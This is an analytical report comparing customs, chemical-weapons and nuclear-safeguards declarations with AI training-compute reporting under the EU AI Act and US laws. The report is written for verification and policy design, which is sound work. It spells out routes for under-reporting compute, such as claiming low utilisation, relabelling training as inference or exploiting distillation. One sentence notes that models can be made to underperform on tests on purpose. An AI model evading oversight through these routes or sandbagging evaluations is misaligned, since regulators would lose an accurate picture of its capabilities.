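# Self-Declaration and Inspection: Customs, Chemical Weapons, Nuclear Safeguards and the Reporting of AI Compute

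## How self-declaration works and how a declaration can be false

Self-declaration is a method of inspection in which the inspected party first states what it holds, carries or does, and an authority then checks part of the statement. Importers declare their goods to customs. Governments declare their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and their chemical plants to the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. In recent years a few laws have similarly required developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to report how much computing power they used to train their largest models. The formal statement is a *declaration*, the party that makes it is the *declarant*, and the authority that checks it is the *inspectorate*.

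### Who declares what

Customs is the oldest of these regimes and by far the busiest. An importer or its agent tells the customs authority what the goods are, how many, what they cost and where they come from. A false declaration can lower the duty or bring in goods that the law prohibits.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Member states file declarations with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, listing their chemical weapons stocks and production plants, as well as civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. A government that lies in its declaration can keep a weapon, or the means of making one, and still be treated as a state that gave up both.

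Nuclear safeguards are based on agreements between individual states and the IAEA. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares all its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. A state may be tempted to divert some of the material, or to produce more in secret, without losing access to nuclear trade or provoking sanctions.

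An AI developer declares computation, which includes training models and running them. A model is stored as a large file of numbers. A *training run* is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model. The developer passes data through the model, and software adjusts the numbers step by step to improve the output. *Inference* is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. Both run on accelerators, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Developers wire thousands of accelerators together into a cluster, and a data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters.

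Training compute is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. To estimate a total from the hardware, suppose an accelerator can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 40 percent of that speed in practice. One *accelerator-hour*, meaning one chip available for one hour, then provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Ten thousand such chips working for 90 days provide 21.6 million accelerator-hours, or roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

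Reporting laws set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. A developer just over the threshold can escape those duties by reporting a smaller run. A false declaration would matter more under a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of AI training. A party that cheated on such an agreement could gain a lead over rivals that complied.

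### Why the inspected party speaks first

Inspectors ask for a declaration before they look, even from a party that might cheat, partly because the declarant already has the information. An importer ordered the goods and holds the invoice. An AI developer schedules the work on its own chips, so it knows which jobs it ran and for how long. Without a declaration, inspectors would have to reconstruct all of this from outside.

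Authorities also rely on declarations because they can't inspect everything. In the preamble to the EU's *Regulation* (2026), which sets up a new customs code, lawmakers listed customs authorities' limited capacity to handle the growing volume of e-commerce imports as a weakness of the old code. Nuclear safeguards operate on a much smaller scale, but even there inspectors only make visits. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or little more than two per location on average. A declaration lets inspectors spend that time testing an existing account.

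A declaration also changes the legal position, because an officer who finds something odd in a container may then also have a false statement with a date and a name attached. Under the EU's 2013 customs code, which the new regulation repeals, whoever lodged a declaration became responsible for "the accuracy and completeness of the information given" in it. The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* prohibits bringing in goods by means of a material false statement or a material omission, whether or not the government stood to lose any revenue. Negligence is enough for a violation, even without fraud. In a negligence case, the government has to prove only the act or omission, and the importer then has to show that negligence did not cause it.

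All this assumes that the declarant files something. In January 2026, the IAEA wrote to Iran's government that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material without declarations, reports on the state of the affected nuclear facilities, and access to verify them (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. Such a refusal leaves inspectors with no statement to disprove, so a regime needs a rule for it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an AI agreement could treat non-cooperation as a procedural violation in itself, or presume from it that a substantive violation had occurred.

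### The inspection cycle

Each regime follows the same order: declaration, selection, check, discrepancy, resolution and, where necessary, sanction. For example, an importer declares 400 cartons of cotton shirts. The customs authority cannot open every container, so it selects some, including this importer's. Officers carry out a *spot check*, a close examination of a selected part of what the importer declared, and count 460 cartons.

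The 60 extra cartons are a *discrepancy*, a mismatch between a declaration and other evidence. They do not by themselves show that the importer lied. A clerk may have copied the number from an earlier order, or the factory may have shipped too much, so the next step is to ask the importer. Under the U.S. Code, customs ordinarily sends the importer a written notice that gives the facts behind the allegation and the degree of fault alleged. The importer may answer in writing and in person. Customs issues a penalty claim only if it then decides that a violation occurred. Clerical errors do not count as violations unless they are part of a pattern of negligent conduct. An importer that discloses a violation before learning of a formal investigation faces a lower maximum penalty. This gives importers a reason for *self-correction*, which means reporting their own errors before the inspectorate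 finds them.

Inspectors need a resolution step because they find problems often, and treating every deficiency as deceit would soon leave them no time for anything else. Schuler (2026), in *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies*, reported that more than one in ten of the cargo units that government authorities inspected in 2025 had safety deficiencies, with problems in how shippers declared, packed and secured containers. The figure is weak evidence of fraud because it combines bad paperwork with bad packing. It also covers only the units that authorities chose to inspect, which may be worse than the rest.

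Customs authorities can both find a violation and claim the penalty, which international inspectorates mostly cannot do. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, primarily through the UN Security Council. A government that lies about its nuclear material therefore has to weigh both whether inspectors will find out and whether other governments will then act.

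### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can fail by being incorrect or incomplete. It is *correct* if what it states is true, and *complete* if it includes everything the declarant had to declare. An inspector can test correctness by comparing a record with the thing it describes, such as a drum's recorded weight with its actual weight. Completeness is much harder to test because the inspector has to look for things that appear in no record.

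In the early 1990s, the IAEA learned that a correct declaration can be incomplete when Iraq turned out to have a clandestine weapons programme. According to Richard Hooper, who managed the agency's reform programme in that decade, inspectors used to confirm that a state's initial report was correct and then proceed location by location, tacitly assuming that it was also complete (IAEA, 2003). This method gave reliable assurance about declared material but had limited capability to deal with anything else. The agency lacked the means to cover all nuclear material in such a state, although it had always had the legal right and duty to do so.

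The IAEA tested a different approach in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after dismantling its nuclear weapons, according to a history by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021). The agency's governing board asked for a check that the country's initial report left nothing out. Inspectors went through the operating histories of its facilities, compared declared amounts with other information and followed up on discrepancies. North Korea went through a similar exercise. According to Hooper, South Africa cooperated throughout a long and difficult process that eventually succeeded, while North Korea cooperated well at first but quickly became less cooperative once problems surfaced. As of 2003, the agency still could not conclude whether North Korea's initial report was complete. Hooper also noted that such checks may require access to people and places that the state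 has no legal duty to grant. Inspectors can often check whether a declaration is correct even when the declarant is unwilling, but they depend heavily on the declarant's help to establish whether it is complete.

The work remains slow even where states have accepted wider inspection. The IAEA's most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, including any it might have failed to declare. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with the necessary agreements in force.

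States with little or nothing to declare are a special case. By March 2003 about 120 states had, or expected to have, a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures while a state has no more than minimal amounts of nuclear material. Hooper wrote that for most of these states correctness and completeness are the same thing, since a state that declares nothing is correct only if it has nothing to declare. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that the original form of the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system. The agency no longer draws safeguards conclusions for the states that still use that form, of which there were 15 in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI developer that reports nothing because all its runs fall below a compute threshold is in much the same position. There is no individual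 record to test, so the only way to check the claim is to look at everything the developer did.

### Three kinds of false declaration

Correctness and completeness are enough for a legal definition, but inspectors need finer categories because detecting that something is missing from a building they can enter takes different work from finding a site that was never declared.

| Kind of false declaration | Cargo | Compute |
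|---|---|---|
| A wrong record | An importer declares lithium batteries as plastic toys | A developer reports a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 8 × 10²⁴ |
| A record missing from a known site | A crate sits in a supervised port warehouse and appears on no declaration | Chips in a declared data centre spend three weeks on a run that the developer leaves out |
| An undeclared site | A boat unloads at a private jetty that customs officers do not know about | A developer trains a model on several thousand chips in a building that the inspectorate has never heard of |

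Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses and arrived at nearly the same division for AI. They ask a verifier to establish that declared uses of compute are accurate, that known clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses, and that no undeclared large clusters exist. They count a hidden cluster inside a known data centre as an undeclared cluster, but for an inspector who can walk through the building, it is closer to a missing record.

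A developer can also break the rules without making a false declaration. It may truthfully declare that it trained on prohibited data, or released a model without a required approval, and hope that nobody reads the declaration closely.

One kind of false declaration can turn into another, depending on what the developer must report. For example, a declared data centre with 10,000 accelerators supplies 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer has to report only its large training runs, it can hide one by leaving it out. If it has to account for all 7.2 million hours, leaving out a run makes the total fall short, so it must enter those hours falsely, most simply by labelling them as inference. Requiring a full account therefore replaces a missing record with a false one, which helps because an inspector can at least pick out a false record and test it.

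The *detection probability* is the chance that an inspectorate finds a given false declaration. Suppose it is 90 percent for wrong records, 60 percent for records missing from known sites and 10 percent for undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues argue that the strength of the whole regime is then close to the lowest of these figures, 10 percent, because a rational violator needs only one route and will choose the one least likely to be detected. They allow for exceptions. A secret data centre costs far more than a false log entry, so some violators would accept a greater risk of exposure to avoid building one. A violator could also spread a large run over several routes and keep each part small enough to escape detection.

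### What a finished computation leaves behind

Declarations in the older regimes usually cover physical things that last for a while. An inspector can weigh a drum of uranium months after the operator recorded its weight and compare the two figures. Customs officers can open a container and count what is inside. Large AI computing sites are physical too, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends compute as a basis for verification partly because big clusters can be detected and their capacity measured, while data and algorithms are easy to copy.

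However, counting the chips in a data centre shows only how many accelerator-hours were available last spring, not whether the developer used them for training, for inference or not at all. A chip looks the same afterwards in all three cases. The remaining evidence is mainly logs, model files and an energy bill. The developer's own software writes the logs. A model file takes up little space, so it is easy to move or delete. Its size shows how many parameters the model has, but not how much data the developer trained it on. The energy bill comes from someone else, which makes it more trustworthy, but it does not separate training from inference or from the centre's other uses of power.

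An inspector who arrives after the run must therefore mostly compare the developer's records with each other. This is a major reason Baker and colleagues give so much attention to devices that would collect evidence while the chips are working, such as power sensors, taps on the network between chips, and security features that make the chips log their own activity. They do not think today's versions could withstand a determined state.

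## What an AI developer has to declare, and in what units

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any other law to a customs declaration for computing, because it requires a developer to state an amount. The relevant chapter covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train one, the law presumes that the model is among the most capable and so carries "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

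### What each law asks for

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for a notification that gives the developer's estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains how the developer arrived at it. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgement. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

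When a developer notifies the Commission, it may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, it can reverse that decision if it relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If a developer never notifies the Commission of a model over the threshold, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer.

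Developers do not have to notify the Commission of models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but most must still keep a compute figure on file. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that the technical documentation for every general-purpose model must include the computing resources used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can request this documentation. As a rule of thumb, it treats a model as general-purpose if the model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation requirement, unless the model carries systemic risk. The developer of an open model with a declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore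 not have to notify the Commission or keep the documentation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, uses compute only to decide which developers it covers: those whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and the largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. None of these documents has to contain a compute total. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk practices while government bodies verify what they claim. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and New York's also has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The AI Act is thus the only law in this group that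 plainly requires a compute figure.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for models and also required companies to report where they had large computing clusters. Erben and colleagues put the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 accelerators at 10¹⁵ each. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to disclose where their chips are.

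Congress has not replaced the order. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on a bill that three senators were negotiating. The bill would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the bill would require developers to report compute figures. The state laws it might override do not require those figures.

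### Who can check the figures

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market at that date. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also demand documents. A few days before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use these powers had 36 staff.

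The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of general-purpose AI, says he found the office very cooperative before August. He reads the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to have their documentation ready. The office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies or list training compute among the subjects.

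The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter more for compute than its formal powers, because documents come from the developer and access to a model shows only its behavior, which is indirect evidence of how much computation went into it. Erben and colleagues note that, to verify compute directly, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

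### Two ways to count

An importer can count cartons, but nobody counts floating-point operations one by one. A developer calculates the total from other quantities, and the Commission lets it choose between two methods. One starts from the hardware:

**training compute = number of chips × time in use × peak speed × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the developer achieves. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend some time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60 percent.

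A developer that has 100,000 accelerators for 90 days has 216 million accelerator-hours available. As assumed earlier, each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second at 40 percent utilisation. Its peak speed is close to that of Nvidia's H100 in the 16-bit number format that developers have commonly used for training. If the developer used the whole cluster for training for all 90 days, it would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

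| Training run | Accelerator-hours | Share of the 90-day total | Time on all 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 69 million | 32% | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 6.9 million | 3.2% | Just under 3 days |

A cluster of this size can therefore pass the EU threshold over a long weekend.

The other method starts from the model:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

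Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, on which the developer trains it. The 6 comes from the two steps of training. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, software works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the larger run in the table.

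Real figures rarely match so closely. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

Part of the gap comes from utilisation, since a developer that assumes 30 percent when the true figure is 60 percent will report half the compute it used. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers but uses the chip's 16-bit peak speed in its calculation will also report half, because chips typically run twice as fast in 8-bit and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision.

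The hardware method also counts work that the model method leaves out. For example, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. The chips do this work twice, but the Commission does not require developers to count the repetition. If another job shares the chips, the total may also include that job's operations.

The model method is also approximate. It ignores some of the extra work that long texts require, although the effect can be small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a more detailed one gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of only about 6 percent. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the developer has to enter the number of active parameters, because entering all of them would overstate the compute.

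This leaves a dishonest developer some room to under-report. Suppose it used 10.4 million accelerator-hours for a run, which at 40 percent utilisation is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it claims 25 percent utilisation, the total falls to 9.4 × 10²⁴, below the notification threshold. Both percentages are ordinary, so an inspector could confirm every accelerator-hour and still not know which side of the threshold the run was on.

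The 30 percent margin matters in the same way, even for an honest developer. A developer that estimates 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP may in fact be at 10²⁵. On a 10²⁶ run, 30 percent is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the amount that triggers a notification. The guidelines partly address this problem by telling developers whose estimates fall below the threshold to keep monitoring their actual use.

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both calculations and would use the geometric mean of the two, which for figures of 1.0 and 1.4 is about 1.18. They regard a more than tenfold difference between the figures as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. Two figures would expose a careless understatement, and reporting both would take little extra work, because large developers already track their spending on compute closely. But Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a developer's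 own numbers cannot detect fraud in which the developer invents a lower token count to match a lower utilisation rate.

### When to declare

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. It is hard to decide when a developer "knows" that a run that has not happened yet will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues identified six points at which a developer learns more about its final compute use.

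| Point | When | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | The most compute it could have and a rough model size |
| 2. Design of the model | 1–3 months before | The architecture, the amount of data and a preliminary plan |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results from small trial runs, which make the estimate more reliable |
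| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips set aside for it |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | Actual use of the chips so far |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The final total |

The study chose the fourth point. By then, the developer has a confident estimate but has not yet used most of the compute. Notification at the first or second point would give regulators more time to prepare, but developers might report runs that they later change or cancel. At the sixth point the figure is final, but it is too late to prevent anything. The study's summary puts the fourth point three to four weeks before training, while its timeline puts it two weeks before at most. The Commission's guidelines similarly call for developers to estimate the total before the main training run, since developers allocate the chips in advance.

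An early declaration also helps because a finished computation leaves little evidence behind. If inspectors know about a run beforehand, they can ask the developer to preserve logs or arrange measurements while the chips are working. The AI Act's two-week limit was not designed for this. In the example above, a developer that commits its chips four days before a 10²⁵ run will have finished training about a week later. If it waits the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the Commission may hear of the run only after it is over.

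Erben and colleagues suggest a second, more detailed declaration at the end of training and a third when the developer has finalised the model. They also want the first to include more than the Commission asks for in its guidelines, including the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the shortest and longest planned duration. The developer then could not claim a lower utilisation rate later without contradicting its first declaration, though it could still choose a convenient rate at the start.

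Some training has no clear beginning or end. A developer may update one model for years, adding compute gradually, without ever committing the resources at a single moment. For such cases, the study would tie the declaration to the moment a developer commits to a programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

### Which computation counts

Even with perfect records, two developers could report different totals for the same work, because each has to decide which work counts as training. The AI Act counts computation from activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. Under the general rule in the Commission's guidelines, developers should include all compute that contributed to those capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions.

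Two common techniques, synthetic data and distillation, cause much of the difficulty. *Synthetic data* is training material generated by an AI model, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In *distillation*, a developer uses the outputs of one model, the teacher, to train another, usually smaller one. Both move some of the computation out of the main training run. The Commission and the study it commissioned sometimes differ on which of this computation counts.

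| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Building one model out of several trained ones | All their training compute counts | For mixture-of-experts models, only the largest counts |
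| Experiments that fail | Do not count | Do not count |

The Commission says that a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, for example, must count the computation for all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude computation spent generating synthetic data because the data keeps its value for other models, much as a purchased dataset would, and because auditors may not be able to tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

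The choice of reading can decide whether a developer has to declare at all. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate private training data. The Commission's reading counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the developer must notify. The study's reading counts only the training, which leaves the developer below the threshold. Since the guidelines are not binding, a developer that reported nothing could argue that it had read the law in good faith. It could also remove the data generation from the total by publishing the data, but its competitors could then use the data too.

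In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts uses the same kind of computation as answering users' questions, so a developer can easily record it as inference. For example, Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to train on it. A developer that counted only the training step would miss more than 99 percent of the total. The self-play would count under the Commission's general rule. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion, because the moves came from the current version of the model being trained and would be of little use for training another.

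Language models have so far used a smaller share of their compute for this stage. The study cites an estimate of about 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, and says that it would probably not have predicted such a shift a year earlier. It would also excuse developers from tracking minor techniques in detail if these add up to less than 20 percent of the total. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that limit is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the amount that requires a notification.

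Distillation allows the largest legal omission from a developer's declared compute. A developer could train a teacher model with 10²⁶ FLOP, use it to train a smaller model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and sell only the smaller one. It must count the computation used to generate private training data with the teacher, but not the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher. It may not have to notify the Commission about the teacher either, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Erben and colleagues would not count the teacher's training because nobody can reliably work out how much of it ends up in the smaller model's abilities. Their reasoning about measurement is sound, but excluding that training leaves the declared total with little connection to the resources that produced the model.

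When a company keeps training a model, the Commission counts all of that later development as part of the same model, so the compute used for updates counts toward the threshold. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary. A company could therefore use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and stay under that limit.

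### The dispute over compute thresholds

Counting FLOP is worthwhile only if the total is related to a model's risks. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that this relationship is weakening. She pointed out that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that better data and training methods can improve a model without much additional compute. She also objected that neither the 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ threshold has a clear scientific justification, that fixed thresholds soon go out of date, and that the rules did not specify how to count compute for newer kinds of model.

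Erben and colleagues concede much of this. In one of their examples, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 percent on a school mathematics test after further training that used about 2 percent of its original compute. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which no measure of training compute includes. They still find that, overall, more compute has gone with better general performance over many years, and that later refinements seem to work best on models that have already had extensive basic training.

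The paper's main reply is that the threshold is meant to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, so neither 10²⁵ nor any other number has to mark the point where danger begins. For a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous, the paper points to the Commission's separate power to designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. In response to the complaint about fixed numbers, it proposes that a permanent expert body keep the threshold under review.

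The reply about designation is weaker than it looks, because the Commission can designate a model only if it knows enough about it, and a developer below the threshold does not notify it. The Commission would have to learn of the danger from the model's documentation, outside testing or an insider.

The alternatives to compute also have problems. A threshold based on training cost would measure much the same thing as compute, but regulators would have to decide which salaries and experiments to include and adjust for falling prices. A threshold based on test scores would be closer to what regulators care about, but developers cannot report scores before training a model, and they can train or instruct it to do badly on purpose. Compute is the only one of these measures that developers can estimate in advance and outsiders can check, at least roughly, against physical equipment.

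The EU's current threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has fewer defenders than the general idea of a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, which many companies can afford, and recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can make the change without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months.

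A higher threshold would make false declarations harder to conceal. In the 90-day example, a developer that hides a 10²⁵ run has to explain 3.2 percent of its accelerator-hours, which it could plausibly attribute to maintenance, failed jobs and small experiments. To hide a 10²⁶ run, it would have to explain almost a third of them. But regulators would no longer be notified of runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, including those that produce the efficient models Hooker's argument is about.

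## Choosing which declarations to inspect, and how many

In the 90-day example, a developer has to falsify the records for 3.2 percent of its accelerator-hours to hide a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Its chance of being caught depends on how many records the inspectorate examines and how it picks them. Customs authorities have the longest experience of this choice, because traders file far more declarations than officers can check.

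### From filing to audit

The United States starts selecting containers for inspection before they are loaded onto a ship. According to GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, importers and carriers send cargo details to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) at least 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. CBP runs the data through an automated risk analysis, and officers review the shipments that look suspicious. They can try to clear up a discrepancy with the importer, ask officials at the foreign port to scan the container or, if doubts remain, forbid the carrier to load it.

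CBP's policy is to scan every arriving container for radiation. Officers also X-ray containers that the targeting teams flagged. If an image shows something unexpected, they may move the container to an examination station, unload it and search the contents by hand. They seize any contraband they find and release the cargo if they find none.

Some customs authorities sort declarations into colour-coded channels. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) describes the system at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, where each declaration receives a risk score from 1 to 9 and a recommended channel. Goods in the blue channel pass without inspection. In the yellow channel an inspector checks only the documents, and in the red channel the inspector should also examine the cargo. Inspectors may change the channel at their discretion. They then decide whether the declared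 value, quantity, product type and origin are correct.

About 95 percent of EU import declarations clear within an hour, according to the European Commission. Closer checks often have to wait for an audit of the importer's books after clearance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics* reports that CBP completed 465 such audits in fiscal year 2025 and collected $235.5 million from them, or about $500,000 per audit. By the time of an audit, the auditor usually cannot count the cartons and has to compare invoices, payments and stock records. Inspectors who arrive after an AI training run has finished would likewise have to rely largely on records.

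Official figures for the share of goods that officers check vary widely, mainly because they count different things. EU customs authorities checked 65 of every million imported items in 2025, down from 203 in 2022, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*, citing a Commission report. The number of items quadrupled over the same period to almost six billion, mostly because of online shopping. These figures cover only checks on product rules, such as safety standards. At U.S. land borders, officers scanned 27 percent of commercial vehicles in 2024, up from 16 percent in 2020, according to Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026). Officers can scan a vehicle for contraband without opening it, so these percentages don't measure how much cargo they examine by hand.

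### Trusted traders

Customs authorities also reduce their workload by checking some companies less. In the main U.S. trusted-trader scheme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, a company agrees to meet security standards, such as written procedures for sealing containers, and in return CBP examines fewer of its shipments. CBP visits the company to validate its compliance within a year of certifying it and repeats the validation every four years. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) puts the membership at almost 11,000 companies, which accounted for more than 51 percent of U.S. imports by value in fiscal year 2023.

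The scheme lets officers concentrate on companies they know less about, but it also makes membership valuable to a smuggler. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 480 members, about 4 percent of the total, were involved in about 2,200 security incidents. These incidents, most commonly related to drugs, made up about 1 percent of all incidents in the cargo supply chain. Officers who examine fewer of a member's shipments will also find less in them, so it is hard to compare that 1 percent with members' larger share of imports. GAO also found that CBP lacked complete data on the incidents and clear criteria for punishing members. CBP took no enforcement action after one member's incident in 2021, then suspended the company two years later, after dozens more incidents.

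If an AI inspectorate created a similar scheme, with lighter checks for developers with a good record, most of the world's AI computing power could receive little scrutiny, because a few companies control much of it.

### Targeted and random checks

*Risk-based selection* means checking the declarations that seem most likely to be false. *Random selection* gives every declaration a known chance of being checked, regardless of how suspicious it looks.

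Suppose traders file 100,000 declarations, of which 2,000 are false. A risk model flags 5,000 of the 100,000, and 1,000 of those flagged are false. If customs can check only 1,000 declarations, it will find about 200 false ones by choosing from those flagged, ten times as many as the 20 or so it would find by choosing at random from all 100,000.

However, the other 1,000 false declarations then have no chance of discovery. Officers see a failure rate of 20 percent, when the true rate is 2 percent overall and about 1 percent among the declarations they never check. If traders work out what the model looks for, the false share among unflagged declarations might rise to 10 percent. Officers who check only flagged declarations may not notice. A hundred random checks among the rest would find about one false declaration before the change and about ten after it. Customs therefore needs some random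 checks, even though most of them find nothing.

The published results come largely from targeted checks, so they are a poor guide to how often people make false declarations. EU authorities suspended the release of goods in 53 percent of their product checks in 2025 and rejected them in 15 percent. If 15 percent of all imports deserved rejection, that would be about 900 million items a year, but the true number may be far lower because officers choose what to check. Measuring the difference would require a random sample.

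Figures on dangerous goods at sea, where a false declaration can lead to a ship fire, have the same problem. The World Shipping Council, an industry association, reported that government inspectors found deficiencies in 11.39 percent of the cargo shipments they inspected in 2024, compared with 6.54 percent in 2019. Only seven countries supplied data, and the highest national rate was 54.97 percent, according to *WSC report reveals 11.39% deficiency rate found by government cargo inspection programmes* (Cooper, 2025). The rise since 2019 could reflect worse practice by shippers, better targeting of inspections or a different mix of countries. BIFAlink (2025), a freight trade magazine, attributed 90 percent of the deficiencies to warning placards, container markings and the way shippers had stowed the cargo, so most were not lies about the contents.

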